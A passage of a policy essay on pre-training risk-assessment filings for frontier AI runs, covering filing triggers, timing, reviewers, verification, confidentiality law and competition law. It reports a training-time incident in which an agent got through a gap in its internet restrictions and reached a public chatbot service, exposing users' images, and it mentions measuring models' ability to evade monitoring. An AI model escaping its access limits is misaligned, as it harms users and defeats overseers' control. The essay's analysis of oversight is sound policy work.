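A sensible trigger for filing has to count post-training as well as pre-training, since nobody knows which will matter more next year. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes how companies largely stopped scaling up pre-training after GPT-4 and put their effort into reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, finds the same pattern in OpenAI's figures, with little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

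A company could also split a run into parts. If it trained the example model in four stages of 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP, saving a checkpoint after each, no single stage would reach 10^26. This loophole is easy to close. The rule should add up all the compute that has gone into a set of weights, including reinforcement learning and any earlier run that the company started from.

**Spending.** A cost threshold, like the one in California's vetoed bill, has similar problems and is easier to dispute. The example run's $208 million cost assumes about 104 million chip-hours at $2 each. A company that owns its chips could claim that an hour costs it 90 cents, which would bring the run to $94 million, below a $100 million threshold. A company's total spending on AI development is harder to disguise. A threshold based on that total would cover Anthropic however little compute each Claude model took, but officials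 couldn't use it to identify which of a company's runs deserve attention.

**Expected capability** is closer to what governments care about. But a company would have to submit a forecast only if its own forecast was high enough, so cautious companies would file and overconfident ones wouldn't. A rule could partly avoid this problem by using test results from the company's existing models. If its best model is already within, say, 20 points of a capability threshold, the company would have to file before any run meant to surpass that model.

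### Perplexity as a trigger

In November 2026 Pachocki proposed that AI companies agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a specific milestone. A model with a perplexity of 2 is as unsure about the next token as if it were choosing between two equally likely ones. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects more transformative capabilities when loss, the logarithm of perplexity, falls to about 0.68–0.70 on OpenAI's scale. He doesn't know what those capabilities will be.

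Altman and Brockman backed the measure a week later but didn't propose a first limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

They propose a limit on models, but a government could also use perplexity to decide who has to file. If a company's scaling curve predicted a loss below an agreed level, the company would submit an assessment before starting. This relies on predicting loss, the part of the forecast that companies do best. It would also still work as training becomes more efficient, because a better method lowers the loss even when compute stays the same. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

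Kaplan replied for Anthropic on 4 December. He praised OpenAI for publishing its figures and released Anthropic's, but listed three drawbacks of loss as a basis for a limit. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) gives the details:

- Loss misses progress from reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 on Anthropic's capability index, against 149 for o3. A limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
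- Companies could game it. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost.
- It would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

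These are strong objections to a limit, but the last two are much weaker against a filing trigger, at least where officials can only read and comment. A company that avoided the trigger would only save itself some paperwork, so it is unlikely to reorganise its research to do so. The first objection still applies, so large rounds of reinforcement learning need their own trigger.

Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. If two equally good models each have a total loss of 100 on the same passage, one that divides it into 130 tokens has an average loss of 0.77 per token, while one that divides it into 170 has an average of 0.59. Measuring loss per character would fix this.

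Choosing the text is harder. Outsiders can't check figures based on OpenAI's private code, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026) notes. Companies would need a common text that none of them had trained on, and a government office could reasonably keep it.

Kaplan would track three other things alongside loss: the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are better guides to danger than loss, but before training starts, a company can measure them only on the previous model.

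No single trigger works well, so a law should probably combine several. Total spending could determine which companies the law covers. Those companies would file for any run that exceeded a compute threshold, that they expected to achieve a lower loss than any of their earlier models, or that applied a large amount of reinforcement learning to a model already near a capability threshold. This would include some harmless runs, but a company could cover those in a page or two.

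### How early to file

A filing is useful only if the company still has time to act on the reply. Thirty days is enough for several rounds of questions but not for major security work, judging by Anthropic's decision to delay its next pre-training run by at least six weeks.

Filing much earlier has a different problem, because the company may not have settled its plan. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher quoted in Transformer, considers small experiments essential before a company commits to a long and costly run. The results can change the model's design, and they supply most of the evidence for the forecast. A company that had to file six months ahead would be guessing at both the design and the forecast.

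The company could send the document in two parts. For a run starting on 1 March, it would send the first part on 1 December, 90 days ahead, describing the site, the approximate size of the run and the security measures. It knows these things early, and problems with them take the longest to fix. It would send the final design, the small-model results and the argument for starting on 30 January.

The company loses nothing under either date if it files while it is still preparing. If it files late, idle chips could cost it up to $4.8 million a day, and it could lose time to competitors.

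### When the plan changes

Start dates in filings will often be wrong because companies postpone runs, as OpenAI and Anthropic both did in autumn 2026. A company should never need permission to stop or postpone a run. Before restarting, it should tell officials the new date and what it has changed.

The difficult case is a run that becomes longer than planned or produces a more capable model than forecast. Suppose that on 4 April, after 40 trillion tokens, the model in the mock filing solves 61% of the intrusion tasks, above the 44–59% that the forecast implied for that point. The model is also unexpectedly good at ordinary coding, so managers want to extend the run from 50 trillion to 75 trillion tokens.

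6 × 10^12 × (7.5 × 10^13) = 4.5 × 10^26 FLOP

4.5 × 10^26 ÷ (8 × 10^19) = 5.6 million seconds, or about 65 days

The run would end on 5 May instead of 13 April and cost another $104 million. Any official can check this much in a minute. The new capability forecast is harder, and two reasonable methods disagree:

| Method | After 50 trillion tokens | After 75 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line, at the pace implied by the original forecast | 67% | 82% |
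| The Apple researchers' formula, fitted to the predecessor's 30% and the new 61% | 64% | 68% |

The extended run would score below 75%, the limit of what the company's security can handle, on one estimate and well above it on the other. Both estimates are above 65%, the score at which the company promised to stop, so the original argument for starting no longer holds.

The first step is to repeat the test with more tasks, because the true rate might still be 57%, which is inside the forecast. If the result holds up, officials should be very reluctant to let the company raise its stopping score, which it set before training so that nobody would have to choose it while looking at an exciting model. Better security, but not better coding scores, would be a good reason to raise the stopping score.

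A second 30-day review could cost the company more than the extension itself. If the company filed its request on 6 April, it would get an answer on 6 May, 23 days after the original run ended, and leaving the chips idle for those 23 days would cost $110 million. That would tempt the company to call the extension a new project, or not to mention it. A seven-day review would end on 13 April, the same day as the original run, and cost the company nothing, but it works only if the people who read the first filing are free to read the second.

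The company could have avoided the problem by declaring in January a maximum of 75 trillion tokens. Its small-model results would then have supported a forecast of about 55–68%, and officials could have asked about the overlap with the 65% stopping score before there was a model to steal.

A law also has to define which changes companies must report, and vague wording can leave the definition unsettled for years. The United States passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022. Four years later, there is still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an Institute for Security and Technology commentary on OpenAI's proposals for federal legislation. Specific triggers, such as numerical thresholds, would be safer. A company might have to update its filing if planned compute rose by more than 30%, if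 a test score fell outside the forecast range, or if it added a kind of data that it had promised to leave out.

The company should also have to report serious incidents until post-training ends. In one of the events before OpenAI's September pause, an agent was doing a search task during training. According to 凤凰网科技, it got through a gap in its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot service, which exposed users' images. If a company's duty to update its filing ended with pre-training, it might not have covered this incident.

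### Who would read the filings

To review a filing properly, a team needs someone who can check scaling curves, someone who knows how attackers break into data centres, and specialists in dangerous abilities such as biology or hacking. It also needs a lawyer and someone who has worked on a large training run and can recognise an implausible plan.

The total workload would be modest. If ten companies each filed twice a year and five people spent four weeks on each filing, that would be 400 weeks of work, or about nine full-time staff. At $500,000 each, roughly what a company might pay such specialists, they would cost $4.5 million a year. The filings wouldn't arrive evenly, though, and if four came in the same month, the office would need 20 people at once.

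In the United States, the obvious agency to read the assessments is CAISI, now officially the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is poorly prepared for the job. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article carried by ABC News, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, so the nine readers would cost almost half of it. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of the centre's parent institute has been acting director since. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and in August Congress began asking why.

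Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute, has a budget of roughly $80 million, about eight times as large. The European Commission said in 2025 that its AI Office had more than 125 staff, but these included lawyers, economists and administrators, and only some worked on the largest models. The three bodies' budgets and powers are poorly matched to this task. The British institute has the money but can't require companies to file anything. The EU has legal powers over companies that mostly train their models elsewhere. The American centre is closest to most of those companies but has the least money.

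Khan points out that OpenAI's proposal would require CAISI to evaluate models before release, but CAISI couldn't block a release, and a company could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI could evaluate their models on time. The same is true of any pre-training review that lets a run begin if officials don't respond. If officials have time to read one filing out of four, the other three companies have in effect only notified the government.

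Some proposals would give the work to private assessors. Khan points out that this industry barely exists, and that a government team could be faster and more independent, with roughly five frontier companies to cover. Government readers would still need security clearances, and agencies would need arrangements for sharing classified information with them. Khan thinks setting up these clearances and arrangements could be harder than gathering the intelligence.

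**Independence.** On 8 November the AP reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that officials at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, had reported a plan to move three senior officials to the White House, where they would answer to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.

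Critics told the AP that the government might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money. Both could be right. For a pre-training review, a link to the national cyber director might help, since government knows more about security than about any other part of the filing. But the president's staff also want American companies to stay ahead, and they have friends and enemies among those companies. If officials could block a run, they would need protection from pressure from the president's staff, such as a director with a fixed term and a duty to give written reasons.

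### What officials could check

Some of the mock filing's claims leave traces outside the company, and others depend almost entirely on its honesty.

| Claim | Independent evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The cluster has 100,000 chips | The chip maker's sales records; the site's power supply | Whether the company also rents chips elsewhere |
| Pre-training uses at most 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Electricity use; cloud bills if the company rents | Which model the chips were training |
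| Security suits a model at the 75% threshold | Inspections and attempted break-ins | Whether an employee will steal the weights |
| The data include no biological sequences | Random samples of the data | Rare material in a huge collection |
| The model will solve 50–65% of the tasks | Results from small models | Abilities that the tasks don't measure |
| Staff will use the model for AI research | Embedded evaluators; employees | Whether managers will change their minds |

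**Power and chips.** If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, the cluster needs about 150 megawatts. An electricity company would notice that. Its meters can show that the site ran at full power for 43 days, and that duration and the number of chips give the maximum compute the company could have used. But meter readings can't show whether the company did one large run or three smaller ones, or whether it was training models or serving customers.

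Cloud companies know more, because they bill customers for chip-hours and can see how many chips are working together. A bill for far more than 104 million chip-hours would be a good reason to ask questions. But the company in the mock filing owns its cluster, so it holds the most detailed records itself.

**Forecasts.** A government could partly check a capability forecast by picking one of the company's small models, having someone repeat its training run under supervision and seeing whether the result matched the filing. A model trained with one ten-thousandth of the example run's compute would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is about ten and a half hours of training on 1,000 of the same chips and costs around $21,000. A match would show that the company hadn't invented its data points, but not that the curve continues smoothly to the full-size model.

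Data are much harder to check. If officials read 10,000 documents chosen at random and found no biological sequences, they could be 95% confident only that such documents made up less than about 0.03% of the collection. In a collection of 50 trillion tokens, that could still be 15 billion tokens if the documents were of average length, enough for many thousands of virus genomes. A software search of the whole collection would do better, but the company would probably have to run it. The company could also file a digital fingerprint of its data, a short code that changes if anyone alters the files. Investigators could later use it to tell whether the company had trained on the data it declared.

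**People inside the company.** Outsiders see little evidence of what a company intends, so officials have to depend on people who see the work. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei promised them access similar to an employee's. An evaluator with that access could compare the filing with the actual run's settings and with the forecast managers used to approve the budget. If the company gave the government a forecast of 50–65% and its own managers one of 70%, the evaluator might well be the only outsider to find out. The evaluators' agreement with the company would have to let them tell the government.

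Employees may notice a false statement before an evaluator does, but only if they know what the company filed. If only a few executives have read the confidential filing, whistleblowers are very unlikely to expose one. The engineers responsible for the data, the cluster and the tests should each sign their part of the filing. They would also need a government contact to whom they could report false statements, and protection from dismissal if they did.

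### False statements and routine filings

Lying to a federal agency about something important is already a crime in the United States, punishable by up to five years in prison. The EU can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of turnover, the same maximum as for other violations, for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information when it asks for it. It is harder to decide which wrong statements a pre-training law should punish.

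An inaccurate forecast shouldn't be an offence, because if it were, companies would make their forecast ranges uselessly wide. A company should face a penalty if it files a forecast its own managers don't believe, leaves out a small-model result that doesn't fit the trend, or knowingly misstates facts such as the compute budget or the number of people with access to the weights.

Fines alone would have to be very large to deter companies from hiding problems. Suppose a company hides unfinished security work to avoid a 20-day delay that would cost $96 million. If it has a one-in-ten chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed $960 million before honesty becomes cheaper. Raising that chance to one in two lowers the threshold to $192 million, which is a good reason to fund evaluators and inspections. Personal liability for whoever signs the filing would probably worry executives more than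 either fine.

Most bad filings will be careless rather than dishonest. The second filing might copy the first, officials might accept it without questions, and by the fifth a junior employee might only be changing the dates, all without anyone breaking the law. A checklist makes this more likely, because a company can complete every item without anybody thinking about what might go wrong with that particular model.

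Khan wants rules for company disclosures to specify which fields a report contains, how detailed they must be, how often it is due and who receives it. Similar rules would make pre-training filings easier to compare, but fixed fields also make it easier for companies to reuse old answers. Officials could discourage this by asking for information that has to change, such as the biggest difference from the previous run and the least accurate forecast in the previous filing. They could also choose a few filings a year at random for a much deeper examination, which would include repeating a small run and attempting a break-in.

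They should also score the forecasts against the results. If a company says it is 80% confident in each of its forecast ranges, about one result in five should fall outside them. If none ever do, the ranges are too wide, and if half do, the company doesn't understand its own models. A company that knew its forecasts would be scored would have some reason to put its best people on them.

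## Confidentiality

The details that make a filing useful to officials, such as exact dates and frank admissions of weak security, would also be useful to rivals and thieves. A company that expects leaks will write less, so officials will learn less. But if everything stays secret, the public can't tell whether the review does any good.

### Four kinds of secret

**Commercial secrets** include the company's data sources, the model's architecture and the release date. A leak would hurt the company and help its rivals. Belfield points out that a competitor that knew when a run would end could change its own plans to release first, and that planned compute reveals much of a company's costs. The public would lose much less from a leak and might even benefit from tougher competition.

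**Security secrets**, such as how the company guards its cluster, are more dangerous to leak. A thief who learns that 400 employees can read the checkpoints could try to bribe or trick any of them. If the thief stole the model, the company would lose its lead, and the thief could use the model to attack others.

**Hazardous knowledge** is knowledge of how to get dangerous help from a model, such as which fine-tuning examples make it much better at breaking into computers. A leak harms the public but may not harm the company, so the company has less reason to guard this knowledge than its trade secrets. The same method may also work on models that anyone can download. The UK government suggests that companies could publish summary results of tests for dangerous abilities, but warns that publishing detailed techniques for drawing out those abilities may be harmful.

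**Market-sensitive facts** are those that would move a listed company's share price, and they have mattered more since Anthropic went public. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) priced 980 million shares at $83 each and expected trading to begin on Nasdaq the next day. Lotz reports that Amodei revealed the six-week delay to pre-training less than two weeks after the company's market debut. If the company had sent an amended start date to officials on 23 November, the officials would have known about the delay a week before shareholders did. A 5% move in the share price would change the value of the shares in the offering alone by about $4.1 billion. A leak would harm investors who traded with someone better informed.

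The STOCK Act of 2012 makes clear that the US ban on insider trading applies to federal officials. Telling a regulator about a run doesn't oblige a company to tell the market, because the US rule against selective disclosure covers what companies tell investors and market professionals. Each amended filing would still create a new group of insiders, so it would be sensible to bar its readers from owning shares in AI companies or their main suppliers.

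### Sorting the mock filing

Belfield concludes only that the benefits and drawbacks of publishing most items "must be weighed against one another", so the sorting below is a judgement. The public version would come out a few weeks after pre-training ended, because publishing it on the day of filing would reveal to rivals that a run was about to start.

| Part | Public | Government only | Kept by the company for inspection |
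|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | A coding agent and assistant, which staff will also use for AI research | When staff and customers will get access | Nothing |
| Model and data | No biological sequence data | 1 trillion active parameters; 50 trillion tokens; same architecture as before; rough mix of data | The data and a full list of sources |
| Compute | More than 10^26 FLOP | 3 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training, 6 × 10^25 for post-training | Detailed records of what the chips did |
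| Dates and place | Nothing before release | 1 March; 43 days; the site and its 100,000 chips | Plans of the building |
| Forecast | The 75% threshold | Predicted scores and small-model results | The 200 tasks, and the methods for getting the best performance from the model |
| Safeguards | Whether security meets the company's own standard; the rule that a score above 65% stops the run | What kind of attacker the site can keep out; how many people can copy the weights | Network diagrams; reports of attempted break-ins |
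| Testing | The names of both groups, their six weeks and their access | Nothing more | Nothing |
| Argument | A summary, including the main remaining risk | The full argument | Supporting data |

Even publishing the dates of the run can reveal how much compute it used, because competitors can do the same arithmetic that officials would use to check the filing. If competitors know the run took 43 days, and can estimate the number of chips from the site's visible power supply, they can work out that the company used about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. If they also learn the number of parameters, they can calculate the number of tokens.

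A competitor can learn little from a forecast on the company's own private tasks alone. But if the company has already published the previous model's score of 30%, thieves could learn from a forecast of 50–65% that a much better hacking tool will soon exist, and investors could learn that the company expects a big improvement. It makes sense to wait until release to publish the forecast, next to the actual score. The threshold and the stopping rule are promises, and the public can't judge whether the company kept them without knowing what they were.

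Belfield proposes that the company say publicly whether its security is good enough to meet its commitments, and give the government the details. The UK government suggests that some of this information could go directly to security agencies, which are better placed to spot weaknesses, though even they rarely need their own copy of a network diagram.

The testing plan is the easiest part to publish. Belfield doubts that companies would object, since they name their testers in system cards anyway. Naming the testers early could make them a target for hackers, but so few groups do this testing that attackers can already guess who they are.

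Many companies would probably keep more of this information confidential, starting with the small-model results, which show how well their training methods work. They would certainly resist giving anyone a full list of data sources. A writer who suspects that a company trained on her books would want that list made public, and could argue with some justification that the company is hiding evidence by calling it a trade secret.

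Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) propose different limits in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two of the co-authors worked. Under their proposal, only government would receive information about upcoming training runs, including architecture, compute and data. Government, rival developers and independent experts would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous abilities and descriptions of security standards. For biology, this includes details of the fine-tuning that testers used. That is a wide group to give material that could help someone make a weapon, although the experts would need very good information security to take part.

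CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that companies should publish enough evidence, including results from tests and forecasting exercises, for outside experts to judge for themselves how well risks are managed. Under that approach, the forecast and most of the argument would become public. CSET accepts that dangerous capabilities may need more careful handling, at least for a while, but sees strong reasons to disclose even fairly sensitive information, because people outside government can't respond to risks they don't know about.

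### What the law protects

**The US exemption for business information.** The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone ask for records that a federal agency holds, so people could request a filing sent to CAISSI. Under Exemption 4, the agency can refuse to release trade secrets, or confidential commercial or financial information that it obtained from a company. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court ruled that the exemption doesn't require proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. Information is confidential at least when the company normally keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The court left open whether that promise is essential, so a filing law should promise confidentiality.

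The exemption has gaps. An agency must still release any parts that it can reasonably separate from the secrets, and since 2016 it has been allowed to withhold the rest only if it foresees actual harm from disclosure. Officials' own opinions of a filing don't come from the company, so the agency would need another reason to withhold them, such as the exemption for internal deliberations. FOIA also has no exemption for hazardous knowledge as such. If a dangerous fine-tuning method had no commercial value, officials might have to classify it to keep it secret, and reviewers without security clearances then couldn't read it.

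**The Trade Secrets Act.** FOIA exemptions allow an agency to keep secrets but don't require it to. The Trade Secrets Act adds that duty by making it a crime for a federal official to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority. An official who does so can lose their job and go to prison for up to a year. The agency normally has to warn the company before releasing its information under FOIA, and the company can then sue to stop the release.

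However, the Trade Secrets Act is weaker than it looks. It doesn't stop officials from passing a filing to colleagues who have a legitimate use for it, and FOIA doesn't authorize agencies to withhold anything from Congress. The company can't sue a leaker under the act, so it has to rely on federal prosecutors, who work for the same government as the leaker. The act's wording also covers people who are officials when they disclose the secret, so it may not cover someone who reads the filing, resigns and then discloses it. Ordinary trade-secret law would still apply to that person, but the company would have to find out about the leak and prove it.

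The Defense Production Act, which covered the training reports that the Biden administration collected, offers stronger protection. If a company requests confidentiality for information obtained under the act's investigative powers, officials may not disclose it unless the president decides that withholding it is against the interest of national defence. Anyone who wilfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. Reports filed voluntarily or under a different law wouldn't get this protection. The president's power to lift it also matters if the company is in a dispute with the president.

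**Article 78 of the EU AI Act** requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the act to protect trade secrets and source code, request only the information they strictly need, and keep it secure. They must also delete it once they no longer need it, so an office that wanted to compare forecasts with results a year later would have to include that among its stated purposes from the start. A separate treaty rule obliges EU officials to keep companies' secrets even after they leave their jobs, which is clearer than the American position.

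Article 78 still lets authorities exchange information with one another and issue warnings. They may also share confidential material with regulators in other countries under suitable agreements, so an American company can't assume that only EU authorities will see its filing. Under a separate EU law on access to documents, confidential commercial information can be disclosed if there is an overriding public interest. Article 78 itself sets no penalty for an official who leaks confidential information.

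California's SB 53 has different rules for documents a company publishes and reports that go to the state. The company may redact its published documents as needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years. Nobody outside the company has to approve the redactions, so readers mostly have to trust its explanation.

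The state's public records law doesn't apply to reports of critical safety incidents, reports from whistleblowers or summaries of internal-use risk assessments. The state may share these documents with the governor, the legislature, other agencies or the federal government, but officials must strongly consider the risks first. A complete pre-training assessment that a company volunteered might not qualify for this exemption, because it isn't one of the listed documents. The company would then need to find protection elsewhere in the records law, so it has good reason to ask a lawyer before volunteering anything.

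### Leaks and misuse by government

Hackers linked to China got into the US Commerce Secretary's email in 2023, and CAISI is part of the same department. An office with filings from every frontier company would be a more attractive target than any single company. If, for example, spies have a 3% chance each year of stealing a given company's plans from the company and a separate 3% chance of breaking into the office, filing raises the company's risk from 3% to about 6%. One successful attack on the office would also expose every company's plans.

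A stolen filing is much less serious than a stolen model, but it could help someone steal the model. Kolt and colleagues say developers should send such information under the same high security standard that experts recommend for developers' own systems, because criminals could intercept it. They would also choose recipients partly for their ability to keep secrets. An office as small as CAISSI, with its $10 million budget, would have to spend some of its money on guards and isolated computers before hiring anyone to read the filings.

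**Officials who join rivals.** A government specialist who has read five companies' filings would be very valuable to any one of them. She could keep every document secret and still steer her new employer away from a research direction she knew had failed elsewhere, and this would be almost impossible to prove. US law limits former officials' lobbying on matters they handled, but it generally lets them advise a new employer behind the scenes.

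A 12-month ban on working for AI developers would help, since many plans would be out of date by then. But it would make recruitment harder, and the office would probably have to pay people during the ban. If three of the nine readers proposed earlier left each year, and each still got the same $500,000, that would add $1.5 million to an annual payroll of $4.5 million. That seems a reasonable price for giving companies more reason to trust the readers.

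The US government buys AI from the companies whose plans it would read. It also regulates those companies and is sometimes in conflict with them. In August, Tucker (2026) reported in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* that large technology companies were proposing ideas to keep federal contracts coming, while lawmakers criticised the administration's strategy as "ad-hoc".

The government's dispute with Anthropic is the clearest case. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing national security, and Anthropic said it would disable both for all customers (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Anthropic suspends top AI models after U.S. export control order*). The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls the ban on foreigners using Fable 5 chaotic. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*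 describes the resulting system as an arbitrary form of licensing that took effect only after the model was released. The government and Anthropic had already clashed over military uses of Claude, and the government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

Suppose a company in this position admits in a filing that 400 employees can read its checkpoints. A procurement official could cite the admission as a reason to cancel a contract, and an export official could use it to justify new restrictions. The Trade Secrets Act wouldn't prevent either, because it limits disclosure outside government much more than use inside it. The reporting rule proposed in 2024 would have sent training plans to the office that runs export controls.

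The obvious remedy is a rule that officials may use filings only to assess and reduce the risks of the run, but it would need exceptions. For example, if a filing revealed that foreign spies already had access to a cluster, the officials who read it should be able to tell the rest of the government. The rule would also be hard to enforce, since an official who has read an admission can look for the same fact elsewhere and cite that source instead.

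Kolt and colleagues suggest another kind of protection, a safe harbour from legal liability that arises from taking part in reporting. They worry that a duty to report test results could otherwise discourage companies from testing rigorously. A narrow safe harbour might keep the filing out of court but still let people sue over what the company did. Even so, someone harmed by a stolen model could lose the best evidence that the company knew its security was weak. It would be better to protect honest mistakes in a forecast than a decision to ignore a known weakness.

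### Competition law

Companies could try to avoid these dangers by sharing training plans with each other instead of with the government, but that would raise an antitrust problem. If AI companies privately tell each other when their next runs will start, each learns whether a rival is about to overtake it. A company that knows no rival will overtake it for six months has less reason to cut prices or improve its product. A court could also treat the exchange as evidence that the companies had agreed to compete less.

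When each company sends the same facts to a government office, none of them learns the others' plans, and the filing creates no agreement between competitors. Belfield therefore thinks that sharing sensitive information with governments shouldn't raise competition concerns, and says the same about sharing it with the public. This is slightly less certain for public sharing, because competition authorities have sometimes treated public announcements about future prices as signals between rivals.

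The problem returns if officials pass on what they receive. The UK government suggests officials share commercially sensitive information with industry only in aggregated or anonymised form, but this works badly when so few companies file. Suppose an office publishes the average planned compute of three companies as 4 × 10^26 FLOP. The total is 12 × 10^26, so the company in the mock filing can subtract its own 3 × 10^26 and learn that its two rivals plan to use 9 × 10^26 between them. If only one rival had filed, the company could work out that rival's exact figure.

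In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, agreed to share information directly with each other about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. According to the forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), recipients may use this information only to make frontier AI safer and more secure, and the forum built legal and technical safeguards to comply with antitrust law. The agreed subjects do not include start dates or compute budgets for training runs. A company can use the forum to warn rivals about a new way to get past a model's safeguards, but it should share its training plans with government instead.

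Kolt and colleagues would let a developer receive safety information from others only if it contributes its own, which prevents free-riding. This seems fair for warnings about attacks, but the companies that contribute least may need them most.

### Sharing less, or sharing later

**Tiered disclosure** gives each reader only what they need. The cyber agency gets the security section and biologists get the tests for weapons knowledge, so a leak from either reveals only part of the filing. Kolt and colleagues recommend tiers within government as well as between government and everyone else. But a small core team should read everything, because checking the compute requires both the number of chips and the length of the run, and judging whether the security is good enough for the predicted model requires both the security section and the forecast. That team would be the most attractive target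 for spies.

A **secure reading room** reduces the number of copies. Officials read the filing on a computer with no internet connection, perhaps at the company's office, and leave without a copy. This suits the list of data sources and the methods for drawing out dangerous abilities. It works less well for small-model results, because a specialist may want to spend several days fitting curves to them with her own software. Officials also need notes to remember details, and those notes become sensitive documents.

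FOIA covers records that an agency has created or obtained and controls. If officials read the filing in a reading room and it never leaves the company, journalists and researchers may have nothing to request, even years later. Companies might well prefer reading rooms for that reason.

**On-site inspection** is best for things that documents describe badly, such as whether visitors can walk into the server hall. Inspectors can check whether the company's defences exist without the company having to send out a map of them. But inspectors see only one day, which the company has had time to prepare for. They also remember what they saw, so there is still a risk that officials will take this knowledge to rivals. CSET notes that recent privacy-enhancing technologies let outsiders examine AI systems without compromising intellectual property. For example, an official could search the training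 data for virus genomes and receive only a count.

**Cryptographic hashes.** A company can also keep its assessment private and prove later what it wrote by publishing a hash, the kind of digital fingerprint suggested earlier for training data. The widely used SHA-256 produces a 64-character code, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same code. The company in the mock filing could publish the hash of its assessment on 30 January and the assessment itself at release. Anyone could then compute the hash and check that the company hadn't changed its forecast.

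The method needs some care:

- If the company hashes only its forecast range, a rival can guess it. There are just 5,050 ranges with whole-number ends between 0% and 100%, and a computer can try them all in less than a second. The company should add a long random number to the file before hashing it, and keep that number secret until it publishes the file.
- One hash for the whole filing forces the company to reveal everything or nothing. Separate hashes for each part would let it publish the forecast and keep the security section secret.
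- A dishonest company could publish the hashes of ten different forecasts and later reveal only the most accurate. The government should register one hash for each run.

A hash gives no information about a risk assessment's contents until the company publishes the file, which it might never do. Until then, a cyber agency can't use it to find weaknesses, and a school can't use it to plan. Hashes are a useful addition to a reading room because they prove that the document officials read in February is the one the company publishes in August, but officials still need to read the document itself.

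**Expiry dates** are simpler and would probably do more good. Most commercial secrets in this industry soon lose their value. The start date matters little once the model is on sale, and last year's compute budget is of limited use to a rival. The company could publish the forecast at release, and the compute and dates a year later, unless it gave a specific reason for delay. Descriptions of defences should stay secret for as long as the company uses the site. Methods for drawing out dangerous abilities may have to stay secret much longer.

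### What secrecy costs the public

Secrecy can extend to the review framework itself. The voluntary US framework for reviewing models before release took effect in August 2026, but its text was still unpublished in November. Reddy writes in *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* that within weeks of the June executive order, the government had used the "voluntary" system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, considers the framework voluntary in name only.

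Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents on 7 August and sued on 1 September. Allen (2026) sets out the group's case in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, arguing that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release products and which customers can use them, without oversight from Congress, the public or outside experts. Allen also alleges that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology, and argues that the public therefore has no reason to trust it blindly. This is the plaintiff's view, but people outside government can't easily test it while the rules are secret.

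*Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government responded within two weeks with 132 pages that revealed very little. The two sides then agreed in September on which documents mattered, but the administration still declined to produce the key ones, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

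Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the refusal of 30 October in detail. Officials had found 30 records with a total of 60 pages, and released none of them:

| Records | Pages | Reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security; a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information; privileged advice and deliberation |
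| A draft executive order, which the government cites on legal authority | 7 | Privileged advice and deliberation |
| 28 messages to AI companies naming partners cleared for early access to a model | 46 | National security; the 2015 law; confidential business information |

The government claimed the business exemption for the messages but not for the framework, so companies' trade secrets are not its reason for withholding the framework. There may be good reasons to keep parts of the framework secret, for instance if it describes classified tests of hacking ability. But it probably contains at least one paragraph that officials could safely release, such as how long a review takes or how a company can object to a decision. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's reasons in the documents it examined.

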